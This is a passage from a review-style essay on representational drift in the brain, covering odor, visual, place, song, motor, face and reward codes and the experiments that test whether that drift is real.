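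The learned aversion lasted while the piriform code for the odor changed, but the experiment doesn't show whether the mice used that code. The olfactory bulb also sends signals directly to other regions, including part of the amygdala, which helps link stimuli to fear. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* (2023) describes relatively stable responses in the bulb over months. The aversion might therefore depend on a stable pathway that bypasses the piriform cortex. Silencing the piriform cortex during the escape test, as Driscoll and colleagues did with the parietal cortex, would help test this.

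#### Frequent exposure slows the drift

Schoonover and colleagues also varied how often the mice smelled an odor. Codes for odors that the mice smelled every day drifted by 0.4° a day, compared with 0.9° a day for unfamiliar odors smelled every eight days. Both measurements came from the same neurons in the same sessions, which is further evidence that the drift was not an artifact of losing track of cells.

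In another experiment, the mice smelled a set of odors every day for 16 days and then only every eight days. After the change, the codes for these odors lost their protection and drifted at 1.0° a day, as fast as codes for unfamiliar odors. Schoonover and colleagues compare the piriform cortex to a scratch pad that records recent experience quickly but cannot keep it permanently. If so, smelling other things in the home cage could gradually overwrite the codes for the test odors.

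This pattern resembles what the maintained-function account predicts, since stability lasted only as long as the experience continued. However, exposure only slowed the drift, and it protected the code itself, whereas the account requires only stable output. Frequent experience also does not stabilize every region. According to *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* (2024), studies of place cells have found that experience can make their tuning less stable.

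### Gratings and movies in visual cortex

Neuroscientists long regarded the early sensory areas of the cortex as stable in adults. Schoonover and colleagues suggest that the piriform cortex might be different because its incoming connections lack the spatial order found in the primary visual cortex. There, neighboring neurons receive input from neighboring parts of the visual field, so if a neuron loses one synapse and gains another, the new one probably carries similar information. In the piriform cortex, a replacement synapse could carry information about any odor.

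Codes in the visual cortex are more stable for some stimuli than for others. Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, imaged neurons in mice over several weeks while showing the mice gratings (simple striped patterns) and naturalistic movies. Responses to the gratings were highly stable, while responses to the movies drifted. This difference appeared in several layers of the cortex and in inhibitory neurons, and response strength did not explain it.

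A laboratory that had used only gratings would have concluded that responses in this area do not drift. The comparison also makes a recording artifact less likely, because failing to find the same cells again should have affected the measured responses to both kinds of stimuli. Responses to gratings may depend on a few basic features that orderly wiring preserves, while responses to movie scenes depend on a combination of inputs that is more easily disrupted.

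*Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex* (Deitch, Rubin and Ziv, 2021) also reported drift in this part of the brain. The mice in both studies watched the movies passively, so neither study shows that they continued to perceive them in the same way or could still have acted on them.

### Why a decoder fails after a few weeks

A decoder trained on one day can fail on another if the activity that distinguishes two behaviors shifts to different neurons. A linear decoder multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose that neuron A fires 8 spikes before a left turn and 2 before a right turn, while neuron B fires 5 before either. Training gives A a large weight and B a weight of zero. A few weeks later, A fires 5 spikes before either turn, while B fires 8 before one and 2 before the other. The old decoder can no longer distinguish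 left from right, but a new one that gives B the large weight is as accurate as the old one was at first.

Something similar happened in the piriform cortex. A decoder trained to identify an odor from the first 200 milliseconds of activity after a sniff was right 74% of the time on the day of training and 33% of the time 32 days later, where chance was 25%. Decoders trained on later days worked almost as well as the early ones. In the parietal cortex, decoders also got worse as the gap between training and testing grew, though those distinguishing the two types of trial stayed above chance for the periods that Driscoll and colleagues examined. They concluded that a fixed readout could support some correct choices, but that a readout would probably have to change along with the code to do better.

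These results show that the information remains available but the rule for extracting it from the recorded neurons changes. They are weaker evidence about how the brain itself reads the information, because a downstream neuron may receive input from far more cells than an experimenter records. Decoding across days improved as Driscoll and colleagues raised the number of neurons from 30 to 100, so a decoder with access to thousands might have stayed accurate for longer.

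In Haimerl and Machens's simulations, training a decoder on many days of data helped. But in Schoonover and colleagues' piriform recordings, combining several earlier days of training data did not improve decoding on later days. This is evidence against a hidden set of stable neurons, at least among the 60 or so they recorded per mouse.

In the parietal cortex, the most consistent neurons predicted the type of trial well only near the end of the maze, when the mouse was already turning. Earlier in the run, the least consistent neurons predicted it better, even when the decoder was several days old. Silencing the parietal cortex in the first half of the trial sharply reduced performance, while silencing it in the second half had no significant effect. The mouse therefore seems to need this region when the region's less consistent neurons carry the most information, so the brain probably can't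 avoid the problem of drift by relying mainly on its most consistent neurons.

The success of a new decoder each day can also make updating the brain's readout look too easy, because experimenters train the decoder with the correct answer for each trial. To update its readout in the same way, the brain would need its own source of correct answers, and in the T-maze the reward could serve as one. The mice were already accurate at the start of each day, so any such updating must have kept pace with drift during earlier sessions or taken place between sessions.

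### Four cortical areas over 47 days

Most of these studies recorded from one brain area at a time, so they could not show whether areas drift together. Peters and colleagues recorded from four at once: the retrosplenial cortex, which supports spatial memory, and the visual, somatosensory (touch) and motor cortices. Six mice walked through a figure-8 maze while attached to a robotic arm that carried the microscope and moved with them. In 14 sessions over 47 days, they identified 114,802 different neurons. On average, they could find about half of one session's neurons again in any other session.

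They divided the maze into 36 sections and, for each one, correlated the activity of the population in one session with its activity in another. The average correlation was 0.47 for adjacent sessions and 0.12 for the sessions furthest apart. An exponential curve fitted the decline better than a straight line or a power law:

ρ(Δt) = A · e^(−Δt/τ)

ρ is the correlation between two sessions, Δt is the number of sessions between them, and A, about 0.505, is the correlation that the curve gives for no gap at all. The decay constant τ was 9.5 sessions. At an average of 3.5 days between sessions, this means that the correlation fell to about 37% of its starting value in 33 days, and to half in about 23.

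#### How much stability could remain

If some neurons never changed, the curve should level off above zero. Peters and colleagues tested this by adding a constant to the equation. The constant was small (0.028, with a standard error of 0.016) and did not improve the fit, so they detected no group of neurons that never changed.

That does not rule out a small permanent core. If a fraction f of the neurons kept their tuning forever and the rest lost theirs completely, the correlation would level off near f × 0.505, assuming both groups were about equally active. A constant of 0.028 would then correspond to 5.5% of neurons, and a value two standard errors higher to about 12%. The 7% of consistent neurons in the parietal cortex would fit within this range. The recordings also lasted only about one and a half decay constants, so the claim that resemblance eventually falls to chance is an extrapolation.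 Imaging studies of spines have the same difficulty telling slow loss from a permanent core.

#### Whether behavior was constant

The robotic arm measured the mouse's position, speed, acceleration and applied force. When Peters and colleagues statistically removed the effect of these variables, drift slowed only a little, to a decay constant of 11.4 sessions. Changes in movement were also concentrated in particular parts of the maze, whereas the neural code changed at a similar rate everywhere. Differences in movement are therefore unlikely to explain most of the drift.

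The mice's movement was stable, but the experiment did not test whether their decisions were. The robot kept the mice on a set path and stopped them at the end of each arm, where chocolate milk appeared automatically if that side was active. The mice never had to choose a direction, so there is no record of whether they remembered anything correctly.

The reward also moved from the left in the first ten sessions to the right in the last four. Only one of the 13 pairs of adjacent sessions spans this switch, but every pair ten or more sessions apart does. Some of the decline over long gaps may therefore reflect learning about the new reward site, which the correction for movement would not fully remove. Analyzing only the first ten sessions would avoid this problem.

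#### Drift in step across areas

All four areas drifted at nearly the same speed, with decay constants between 9.1 and 9.9 sessions. Four independent processes could happen to run at the same rate, so Peters and colleagues also looked at departures from the fitted curve. Two sessions that resembled each other less than expected in the visual cortex generally also did so in the motor cortex. The correlation between areas averaged 0.66 and was positive in all 33 comparisons. It fell to 0.49 after the group corrected for movement and left out the first three sessions, when the mice were still getting used to the task, but it was still positive in every comparison.

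This could mean that drift has a common cause, or that areas adjust to one another's changes. It could also come from the measurement, because the same microscope recorded all four areas at once. A blurry image or an unusually drowsy mouse would make that day's activity look different in every area. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical test cannot rule out such shared influences.

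### Geometry that outlasts the tuning

For each session, Peters and colleagues also correlated the population's activity at every section of the maze with its activity at every other section, which gave a table of how similar the codes for any two places were. This measure of representational geometry does not require finding the same neurons again in each session. The tables for different sessions had an average correlation of 0.957, and those for the sessions furthest apart had a correlation of 0.939. Places with similar codes at the start still had similar codes at the end, even though individual neurons had changed their tuning.

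A rotation of the population code would have this effect. Take two neurons and write their activity as a difference from each one's average. If one place produces (3, 0) and another (0, 3), a quarter turn changes these to (0, 3) and (−3, 0). Both neurons now respond differently to both places, but the distance between the two codes is still √18, or about 4.2. In general, if Q is a rotation or reflection and a and b are the codes for two places, then

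|Qa − Qb| = |a − b|

Peters and colleagues searched for the rotation or reflection that best matched one session to another. Applying it raised the average correlation between sessions from 0.33 to 0.98. Part of this increase comes from the method itself, because a rotation in a space of many neurons can be adjusted in many ways to fit only 36 places. Even for shuffled data, the same procedure reached 0.50. The higher value for the real data is mostly another way of expressing the finding that the distances between places were preserved.

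The stable similarities have a less interesting explanation. In almost any code for places, nearby spots activate similar sets of neurons and distant spots do not. The overall table of similarities might therefore have changed very little even if the neurons had exchanged their preferred places at random. Peters and colleagues compared their result with data in which they had scrambled the order of the places. Scrambling destroys the resemblance between neighbors, so it is unsurprising that the real data did much better. The stable tables show that the cortex had a similar kind of map in each session, but they are weak evidence that anything actively protects the geometry. A rotation also does not by itself explain stable behavior, because a readout with fixed weights would still make errors as the code rotated.

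#### Drift that leaves context alone

In *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, Keinath, Mosser and Brandon (2022) found a kind of preserved structure that is easier for a fixed readout to use. Five mice explored one enclosure per day for 32 days while the group recorded a total of 4,070 CA1 cells. The enclosures came in six shapes, two familiar and four intermediate between those two.

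Place codes were compared between every pair of sessions, and the sessions were then arranged on a flat map so that those with similar codes lay close together. The sessions spread out along one direction according to the shape of the enclosure and along another according to the date. The two directions were almost perpendicular in every mouse, with angles between 85° and 100°. The codes for both familiar enclosures also moved in roughly the same direction over time.

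If drift shifts all the codes together in this way, the difference between the codes for two enclosures stays the same. Keinath and colleagues tested this by matching each session to the most similar one in a six-day stretch of recordings from another time. The match identified the enclosure well above chance even when the recordings were more than 19 days apart, although the best match became weaker with time. This method is equivalent to a readout that is never updated. Unlike a shared shift, a general rotation would change the direction that separates the codes for two places.

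Some cells changed mainly with the shape of the enclosure and hardly at all with time, while others did the reverse. Cells with a clear code for shape also tended to keep their spatial tuning for longer, even after controlling for differences in firing rate. A minority of relatively stable cells may therefore carry much of the information about context, which would fit the fixed-parameter account. But the mice explored freely without a task, so their behavior doesn't show whether they distinguished the enclosures equally well throughout. The codes for the two familiar enclosures also grew more different over the month, possibly because the mice were still learning about them.

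An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory*, Rubin, Geva and colleagues imaged mice every two days for 15 days as they ran back and forth on two different tracks for a liquid reward. The place codes for both tracks changed over time, but the difference between them remained stable. Roth and Merriam (2023) found a similar pattern in people in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*. Responses to images drifted, but the dissimilarities between responses to different images did not change.

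Odors are an exception. Schoonover and colleagues compared how similar the neural responses to different odors were to one another on different days. These similarities changed more as the gap between recordings grew, until they differed nearly as much as when the group shuffled the odor labels. The stimuli may explain this. Neighboring places in a maze look alike and always come one after another, which could restore the same relations in any new code, whereas the odors in this study were chemically very different and had no such order. Later brain regions therefore could not have identified these odors by their relations to one another, and would have needed either an updated readout or the steadier signals from the olfactory bulb.

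## Repeated recording of codes for skills, faces and learned values

Motor skills allow a stricter test of drift than places or odors, because cameras and microphones can detect changes of even a few milliseconds in a movement. Motor areas are also close to the muscles, so fewer later stages of processing could compensate for a change in their activity. Some groups have found drift in these areas anyway, but others have found neurons that hardly changed for weeks, in one case in an area where an earlier group had reported drift.

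### Practiced movements in monkeys and mice

Many neurons in a monkey's motor cortex fire most when the arm moves in one direction, called the preferred direction, and less as the movement turns away from it. In *Motor learning with unstable neural representations*, Rokni, Richardson and colleagues (2007) measured this tuning while monkeys performed a familiar task and while they learned a new one. Tuning drifted slowly and randomly during the familiar task, and learning added systematic shifts to this drift. The group proposes that many combinations of synaptic strengths can produce the same movement and that the synaptic changes behind learning are partly random, so the network moves among combinations that produce the same behavior with different neural activity.

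Other groups recorded monkeys in similar tasks and found less change. Clopath, Bonhoeffer and colleagues (2017), in *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations*, point out that estimates of tuning depend heavily on measurement noise. If each day's estimate of a neuron's preferred direction had a standard error of 10°, two estimates would typically differ by about 14° (10 × √2) even with no change in the neuron. Unlike drift, this noise adds the same 14° whether the sessions are two days apart or twenty.

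Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, present data on nine neurons from a monkey that moved its arm to eight targets on eight successive days. None changed its preferred direction significantly. But nine is a small sample, and drift as slow as some groups report might not reach significance in eight days.

Imaging studies in mice have mostly found neurons with unstable responses. In one study reviewed by Clopath and colleagues, mice used their whiskers to detect an object, and most neurons in the motor cortex did not consistently respond to the same thing (licking, whisking or touch) from session to session. A decoder trained on an early session did progressively worse on later ones. Activity became more consistent as the mice improved, so differences in how well the animals had learned their tasks may explain some of the disagreement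 between studies.

*Emergence of Task-Related Motor Cortical Dysfunction in Mice with Progressive Parkinsonism* (2026) imaged the motor cortex of its healthy mice between 14 and 20 weeks of age and classified neurons by whether their activity rose or fell during movement. Only 4% of the neurons whose activity rose, and 10% of those whose activity fell, stayed in the same category at three or more ages. Agreement between ages was 0.27, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Categories can exaggerate change, because a neuron close to the cutoff may switch category when its activity has barely changed. Still, such low agreement would be hard to explain if most neurons had kept strong and stable responses.

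### Two studies of the same song

An adult male zebra finch sings one learned song, which stays nearly the same for years. Its timing varies by less than 2% between renditions. The song depends on a brain area called HVC, which has excitatory projection neurons that send signals to other areas. These neurons fire brief bursts at precise moments in the song, some once per song and others several times. Together their bursts form a sequence that covers the whole song.

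Electrodes can hold one of these small neurons for a few hours at most, according to *Self-organization of songbird neural sequences during social isolation*, so longer studies rely on calcium imaging. In *Unstable neurons underlie a stable learned behavior*, Liberti, Markowitz and colleagues (2016) fitted four finches with miniature head-mounted microscopes and imaged their neurons for five days. By the fifth day, 94 of 234 cells (40%) had significantly changed their activity during the song. They mainly changed in how reliably they fired, with some cells dropping out and others appearing, and few changed when they fired.

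The changes happened mostly overnight. During the day, activity became more consistent and moved back toward the previous day's average. The songs of ten birds also changed overnight and became more consistent during the day, but these changes were much smaller. Liberti and colleagues conclude that sleep actively disturbs the code, perhaps because the brain replays the song imperfectly.

Liberti and colleagues also used electrodes to record inhibitory neurons, which are easier to keep recording. The six they followed kept their firing patterns for weeks or months. The combined activity of many neighboring cells was stable too. They propose that a lasting pattern of inhibition determines when excitatory neurons can fire, while the neurons that fire change from day to day. An inhibitory neuron in HVC probably receives input from many cells, so replacing a few of its synapses would make little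 difference. A few strong synapses probably drive each excitatory neuron, so losing one would affect it more.

#### Stable timing for several weeks

Katlowitz, Picardo and Long (2018), in *Stable Sequential Activity Underlying the Maintenance of a Precisely Executed Skilled Behavior*, reached the opposite conclusion about the excitatory neurons. They used a two-photon microscope to follow 339 projection neurons in eight finches for 2 to 57 days. Of the 333 neurons whose bursts they could analyze, 321 (96%) fired the same number of bursts throughout an average span of 12 days, and only four fell silent.

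The timing was just as steady, with a burst's starting time typically varying by 13 milliseconds across days, or 1.5% of the song. Measurement error could account for most of that variation, since each estimate was uncertain by about 11 milliseconds. The deviations also didn't grow with time, as they would if the code were drifting. In one bird, the group compared 35 neurons across an average gap of 32 days and found that they fired in the same order.

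Katlowitz and colleagues found that HVC hardly swaps projection neurons in and out, even though about 200 are active at each moment of the song, which would seem to leave plenty to spare. This is evidence against the idea that the network drifts freely among equivalent solutions.

#### Why the results differ

Katlowitz and colleagues attribute the instability reported in the earlier study mainly to its microscopes. Head-mounted microscopes collect light from a thick slab of tissue, so they can merge two neighboring neurons into one spot. If the microscope then shifts slightly, one neuron's signal may replace the other's, making a stable pair of cells look like a single unstable one. The risk is high in HVC because its neurons are small and often clumped together. About two thirds of the cells in the earlier study were not visible on all five days, which suggests that the microscope moved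 relative to the tissue.

However, cells that went out of view cannot explain the whole result. Liberti and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the 77 cells that were clearly present every day, and 41 of them (53%) had changed. They also found that the unstable cells had not shifted more within the image than the stable ones. That makes movement a less likely explanation, although checking a spot's position might miss two cells merged at different depths.

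The birds also sang in different situations. Katlowitz and colleagues recorded directed song, which a male performs for a female, whereas three of the four birds in the earlier study sang alone. *Neural dynamics underlying birdsong practice and performance* (Singh Alvarado, Goffinet and colleagues, 2021) describes song sung alone as more varied and treats it as practice. Van der Veldt and colleagues accept that this difference explains the disagreement, with drift during practice and little drift during performance. But the earlier study's fourth bird sang to a female, and at least 32% of the cells changed in each of the four birds. One bird is too few to rule out an effect of the situation, but the situation cannot fully explain the disagreement.

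The two groups also measured somewhat different things. Both found that bursts keep their timing, but Liberti and colleagues saw change mainly in how likely a neuron was to fire. Katlowitz and colleagues counted and timed bursts over an average of six or seven renditions per neuron per day, so a neuron that fired in nearly every song one week and in half of them the next might have counted as stable in their study. This difference in measurement would not explain why so few neurons fell silent in the later study, so the difference in microscopes probably matters most. Two-photon imaging of birds singing alone would help settle the question.

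#### Stable neurons and the two accounts

A neuron that fires at the same moment in a bird's song for weeks may not keep the same synapses. Katlowitz and colleagues suggest several ways HVC could maintain its activity. Its projection neurons are silent when the bird isn't singing, which may protect their synapses from unwanted change, and their intense bursts during singing may strengthen the right connections each time. Singing would then maintain the circuit that produces it, so the maintained-function account could apply to a network in which every neuron keeps its role.

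Feedback from the song seems to have little effect on activity in HVC over a month. In five birds, Liberti and colleagues cut the nerve that carries commands to one side of the vocal organ. The song became distorted and did not recover, so for about a month the birds heard something different from what they had learned. The combined activity in HVC changed no faster than before, though it should have if errors in the song continually adjusted it. But these recordings mainly reflect inhibitory neurons and could have missed changes in the excitatory ones. Over longer periods, adult finches need to hear themselves to maintain their song.

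### Rats that pressed a lever

A finch has a circuit devoted to its one song, whereas mammals use the same motor areas for many movements. Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose circuit can be equally stable in *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system* (2022). They trained six rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat developed its own sequence of movements and kept it for weeks. Bundles of fine electrodes recorded neurons around the clock in the motor cortex of three rats and the dorsolateral striatum of the other three. The dorsolateral striatum is a region beneath the cortex that the rats need to carry out the learned movements.

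Jensen and colleagues averaged each neuron's firing at each moment of the movement, then correlated the averages from different days. The correlation stayed high over two weeks in the neurons they could follow that long, 24 in the motor cortex and 25 in the striatum. The correlation between different neurons was near zero, so the result did not come from a firing pattern shared by all the cells.

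Jensen and colleagues then fitted an exponential curve to each neuron recorded for at least four days, as Peters and colleagues did for populations in the mouse cortex. The median neuron had a decay constant τ of 87 days in the striatum but only 29 days in the motor cortex. The motor cortex figure is close to the 33 days that Peters and colleagues measured for a decline they called drift. The two measures are not strictly comparable, since the first follows single neurons during a movement and the second follows a whole population across a maze. But they are similar enough that the case for a stable motor cortex depends on how Jensen and colleagues interpret the decline.

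#### Short recordings and small changes in movement

Jensen and colleagues argue that short recordings make neurons look less stable than they are. Thirst, hormones and attention fluctuate over days, and in a short recording these fluctuations can look like drift. Neurons with longer recordings had slower declines, but this could have been a selection effect if neurons that changed were also easier to lose track of. To check, the group analyzed only part of each recording from neurons recorded for at least 14 days. The shorter stretches again gave faster apparent drift. Extrapolating to long recordings raised τ to 75 days in the motor cortex and 103 in the striatum.

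Even a τ of 75 days would be too short for a lifelong skill if the decline continued at that rate. The correlation would fall to 67% of its starting value after a month and below 1% after a year. Nobody knows whether the decline would continue, because only 19 of the 1,148 neurons stayed in the recordings for more than 27 days.

Part of the decline reflects changes in the movement itself. The rats kept earning their reward, but their forelimbs moved slightly differently from week to week. *Motor Variability Arises from a Slow Random Walk in Neural State* (Chaisanguanthum, Shen and Sabes, 2014) reports a similar tendency in professional baseball pitchers, whose average movement drifts slowly in addition to varying from one throw to the next.

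Jensen and colleagues tested whether the activity of the rats' neurons changed more between days when the movement also changed more. The average correlation between the two changes was 0.25 in the motor cortex and 0.30 in the striatum. For comparison, they simulated a perfectly stable circuit, in which neurons' activity depended on the recorded movement in a fixed way. The simulated correlations were 0.22 and 0.38, so the real data look much like those from a stable circuit. However, because even a perfectly stable circuit produces such low correlations, the test could easily miss a modest amount of drift.

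The data also come from few animals, and one rat supplied 135 of the 148 motor cortex neurons in the main analysis. An earlier report of stable motor neurons, *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals* (Dhawale, Poddar and colleagues, 2017), is not independent evidence, because Jensen and colleagues reanalyzed recordings from it. *Long-term neuron tracking reveals balance of stability and plasticity in functional properties* (2026) still treats the stability of individual neurons as unresolved.

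#### Stable activity in an area the skill does not need

Rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever task but can perform it without that area once they have learned it, so the stability of its neurons is weak evidence about where the skill is stored. Jensen and colleagues found similar stability during an innate movement, the shake a wet rat uses to dry itself. Circuits further downstream generate this movement, yet neurons in the motor cortex and striatum fired in time with it and remained about as stable as during the lever task, probably because both areas receive steady signals about the movement from elsewhere in the nervous system. The striatal recordings during the lever task are better evidence about the skill, because rats cannot perform the task normally without the striatum.

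Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, told Medical Xpress (2022) that keeping activity stable in circuits that constantly remodel themselves probably requires an active process, and that how it works remains a mystery.

### Aligning populations across days

Few neurons stay in a recording for months, so some researchers compare populations without matching individual cells. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) did this in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, which Neuroscience News covered in *Decoding hidden brain chatter to advance neuroprostheses*. They recorded from motor and neighboring areas of monkeys' cortex for up to two years as the animals made the same reaching movements. The set of neurons their electrodes picked up changed steadily, but the neurons' shared activity patterns could be matched across the whole period.

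The method works because the activity of neurons in a population tends to vary together. A few shared signals, called latent dynamics, can describe most of the activity of hundreds of cells. Suppose a single shared signal, z(t), rises and falls during a reach. In the first month an electrode records neuron A, whose activity, measured from its average, is 2z(t). A year later it records neuron B, whose activity is −3z(t). A decoder that halves its input recovers z(t) from A but gives −1.5z(t) for B. Multiplying B's activity by −1/3 instead recovers z(t).

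With many neurons and several shared signals, matrices replace these numbers:

x₁(t) ≈ C₁z(t) and x₂(t) ≈ C₂z(t)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the activity of the recorded neurons on two days, and C₁ and C₂ describe how strongly each neuron follows each signal. Gallego and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons on each day whose activity matches most closely. If the signals z(t) are the same on both days, a match exists even when C₁ and C₂ are unrelated.

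For that reason, a successful alignment cannot show whether individual neurons drifted. Jensen and colleagues showed this with artificial networks of 250 units that produced five fixed outputs. They trained two networks separately, then built intermediate versions and adjusted each one until it performed well. The resulting series of seven networks had the same output but increasingly different connections. The activity of single units became less and less similar along the series, but the aligned signals stayed as similar as in a network that had barely changed. In the rats, alignment did not increase the similarity between days, which is what one would expect if the neurons had kept their roles.

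The set of recorded neurons can also change without representational drift. In Gallego and colleagues' data, slight electrode movements could explain the loss of previously recorded neurons, even if the brain's code did not change.

Alignment also does not show how the brain would cope with drift if it occurred. It relies on a saved record of the first day's activity, which the brain may lack, just as it may lack the information used to retrain a decoder. A neuron in the spinal cord, for example, has no such record to compare with today's input.

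### Faces and flight routes

Some of the most stable responses on record come from neurons that respond to faces. The Transmitter cites a 2014 monkey study, McMahon and colleagues' *Face-selective neurons maintain consistent visual responses across months*, in which such neurons kept the same responses for up to a year. The researchers implanted fine wires in a face-selective area of the temporal lobe and showed the monkeys many images. They used each neuron's pattern of preferences to help identify it in later sessions. This makes the evidence partly circular, because a neuron whose preferences had changed completely might have looked like a new cell. But at least some neurons must have been very stable, because the same detailed pattern is unlikely to recur by chance over many months.

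Timothy O'Leary of the University of Cambridge suggested to The Transmitter that monkeys may need more stable responses to faces than rodents do. Andrew Fink, who helped find drift in the piriform cortex, similarly suggests that evolution may have favored less random variation in motor areas. Both explanations for the differences between brain areas are plausible, but neither includes a mechanism.

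In van der Veldt and colleagues' comparison of brain areas, drift is greatest in the hippocampus and least in areas close to the senses or muscles. They also note that neurons in the lateral septum, which receives signals from the hippocampus, are more stable than those in the hippocampus. Evidently, later areas do not have to drift as much as their input.

In bats, however, hippocampal neurons can be stable too. Liberti, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *A stable hippocampal code in freely flying bats*, imaged CA1 neurons while bats repeatedly flew the same routes through a familiar room. Most neurons remained active and fired at the same places for days and weeks. The code seemed to change when the lights were off, but the bats' flight paths changed too. When the paths were similar, the neurons responded much as they had in the light.

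The bat and rat studies both suggest that some reported drift comes from changes in behavior that researchers did not measure precisely enough. Such changes may partly explain the apparent drift in earlier hippocampal studies, especially where the animals wandered freely. They are a less convincing explanation for the T-maze experiment, where the analysis accounted for the mouse's running. Species, task and amount of practice also differ between these studies, so careful measurement of behavior may be only one reason the bats' code looked so stable.

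### Learned values

Recordings of codes for skills and faces are only indirect evidence about values, since an animal can know how to make a movement without wanting to make it. Experiments on reward are more direct, but they often measure only a reward association, which is a link between a cue and an outcome, such as a tone and a drop of juice. An animal that is no longer thirsty may still know that the tone predicts juice without wanting any. Unlike an association alone, a preference affects what the animal chooses or pursues. Human values such as honesty are broader still. They apply in situations the person has never met and can outweigh a reward, and people can give reasons for them and revise them.

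#### Objects that once brought more juice

The longest-lasting learned values in this literature were found in monkeys that had learned over many days which objects in a large set brought a big reward and which brought a small one. Kim, Ghazizadeh and Hikosaka (2015), in *Dopamine Neurons Encoding Long-Term Memory of Object Value for Habitual Behavior*, recorded neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger important for reward learning. Many dopamine neurons respond to recent changes in reward, but one group at the edge of a structure called the substantia nigra continued to respond differently to the good and bad objects long after learning, even when the monkey expected no reward.

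These neurons send signals to the tail of the caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum that directs the eyes toward objects with a history of high reward. The learned difference still influenced the monkeys' gaze when it no longer brought them any reward. This is a simple lasting preference, though it may be closer to a habit of attention than to a considered choice.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory lasted long enough to test the effect of disuse. Yasuda, Yamamoto and Hikosaka (2012), in *Robust Representation of Stable Object Values in the Oculomotor Basal Ganglia*, found that neurons in another part of the substantia nigra still responded differently to good and bad objects after more than 100 days without training. The monkeys also still tended to look at the good objects. This favors the fixed-parameter account, unless internal rehearsal kept restoring the difference in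 neural responses.

However, neither experiment followed the same neurons over that time. The researchers lowered an electrode into the brain for each session and recorded whichever cells they found. The results show that the population still encoded the values months later. Individual neurons could have exchanged roles in the meantime, as they do in the parietal cortex, without changing this result.

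#### Fear in the amygdala

Grewe, Gründemann and colleagues (2017), in *Neural ensemble dynamics underlying a long-term associative memory*, used a miniature microscope to follow individual cells in the amygdala of mice for six days. During that time the mice learned to fear a tone that came before a shock, then went through extinction, in which the tone came without the shock. Learning strengthened some cells' responses to the tone and weakened others'. The population's response to the tone became more like its response to the shock, and the greater the resemblance, the more fear a mouse showed. During extinction the two responses became less alike again, but the response to the tone did not return to its original form.

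Since the behavior changed along with the code, this is learning and not drift, but it suggests how a learned aversion could survive drift. If fear depends on the resemblance between the two patterns, both could move to new neurons without any loss of fear, as long as they still resembled each other. Six days of recording is too short to show whether that happens, and Schoonover and colleagues' longer experiment with a feared odor did not include recordings from the amygdala.

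#### Reward cues in the orbitofrontal cortex

In *Single-cell activity tracking reveals that orbitofrontal neurons acquire and maintain a long-term memory to guide behavioral adaptation*, Namboodiri, Otis and colleagues (2019) tracked thousands of neurons in mice over several days of reward learning. The orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, helps animals predict rewards. As the mice learned that a cue predicted a reward, groups of neurons there developed distinct responses to it. The same neurons kept these responses even after the cue had stopped predicting the reward.

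This is the most direct evidence that individual neurons can preserve reward information across days, and the two-photon microscope makes misidentifying neurons less likely than in the amygdala study. But days are short compared with the weeks over which drift becomes obvious in other areas. The responses also persisted after the pairing that produced them had ended, so they may record what the cue used to mean rather than how much the mouse wants what the cue now predicts. Such a record could stay unchanged while the preference built on it disappears.

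## Controlled experiments on what drives drift

The brain's code could appear to drift even if it never changed. An electrode might slip toward a neighboring cell, software might match the wrong cells across days, or the animal might run, look or sniff a little differently each week. At the Janelia meeting, according to The Transmitter, one attendee responded to this suspicion, "I don't want to believe that, but I do." By the end, no one voted for the skeptical view, but this is weak evidence that drift is real, since people who attend a meeting about drift probably take it seriously already. Among those who accepted drift, some voted that it is an unavoidable side effect of learning, and others that it is a way of encoding information.

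David Leopold objects to calling "any violation of the null hypothesis" drift, where the null hypothesis is that neural responses stay the same. His criticism applies even if the recordings are sound. Drowsiness, learning a new task and random changes in synapses would all change responses, but they would cause different problems for behavior. Experiments can separate these causes by holding some constant and varying others.

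### Errors in following cells

Wrong matches between cells, like noise in an estimate of tuning, can produce a steady decline in similarity only if they increase with the interval between recordings. Wrong matches may become more common with time, for instance, because the tissue under the microscope slowly shifts.

The comparisons of movies with gratings, and of rarely smelled odors with daily ones, help rule this out, because such errors should have affected both conditions in each comparison equally.

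Interventions can also test whether apparent drift comes from errors in matching cells between recordings. In the preprint *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) inhibited granule cells in the dentate gyrus while mice repeatedly ran through familiar virtual environments. The dentate gyrus is an earlier stage of the hippocampal circuit, and its signals influence CA1. Inhibiting these cells markedly reduced drift in CA1. It should not have made CA1 cells easier to recognize between recordings, so matching errors are unlikely to explain the drift that disappeared.

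### A virtual track that stayed the same

Drift in early recordings of place cells might also have been a response to differences between sessions. A mouse that returns to a real track may encounter new smells or sounds, or run at a different speed. Climer, Davoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments*, used virtual reality to remove as many of these differences as possible.

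The mice ran on a treadmill surrounded by five monitors, which showed the same virtual track every day. A cone over the nose supplied pine-scented air (α-pinene), white noise covered background sounds, and the cone and drinking water were in the same position each day (Simmons, 2025, *Memories Of Places “Drift” In The Brain*). The treadmill also measured speed, so the researchers could compare runs at the same speed.

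The group used a two-photon microscope to image CA1 in six mice. On the first day they identified 391 place cells. On the fifth day, 164 of these (41.9%) had the same place field, the stretch of track where a cell fires. This is a loss of about 20% a day if spread evenly over the four intervals (0.80⁴ ≈ 0.41). Noise may account for some of it, because a cell that barely qualifies as a place cell one day can fall just short the next day without having changed.

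In some experiments, the group varied conditions such as screen brightness or the amount of scent. Differences in environment or behavior had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. Daniel Dombeck of Northwestern University, the senior author, told Simmons he had been sure that more reproducible conditions would make the code more stable.

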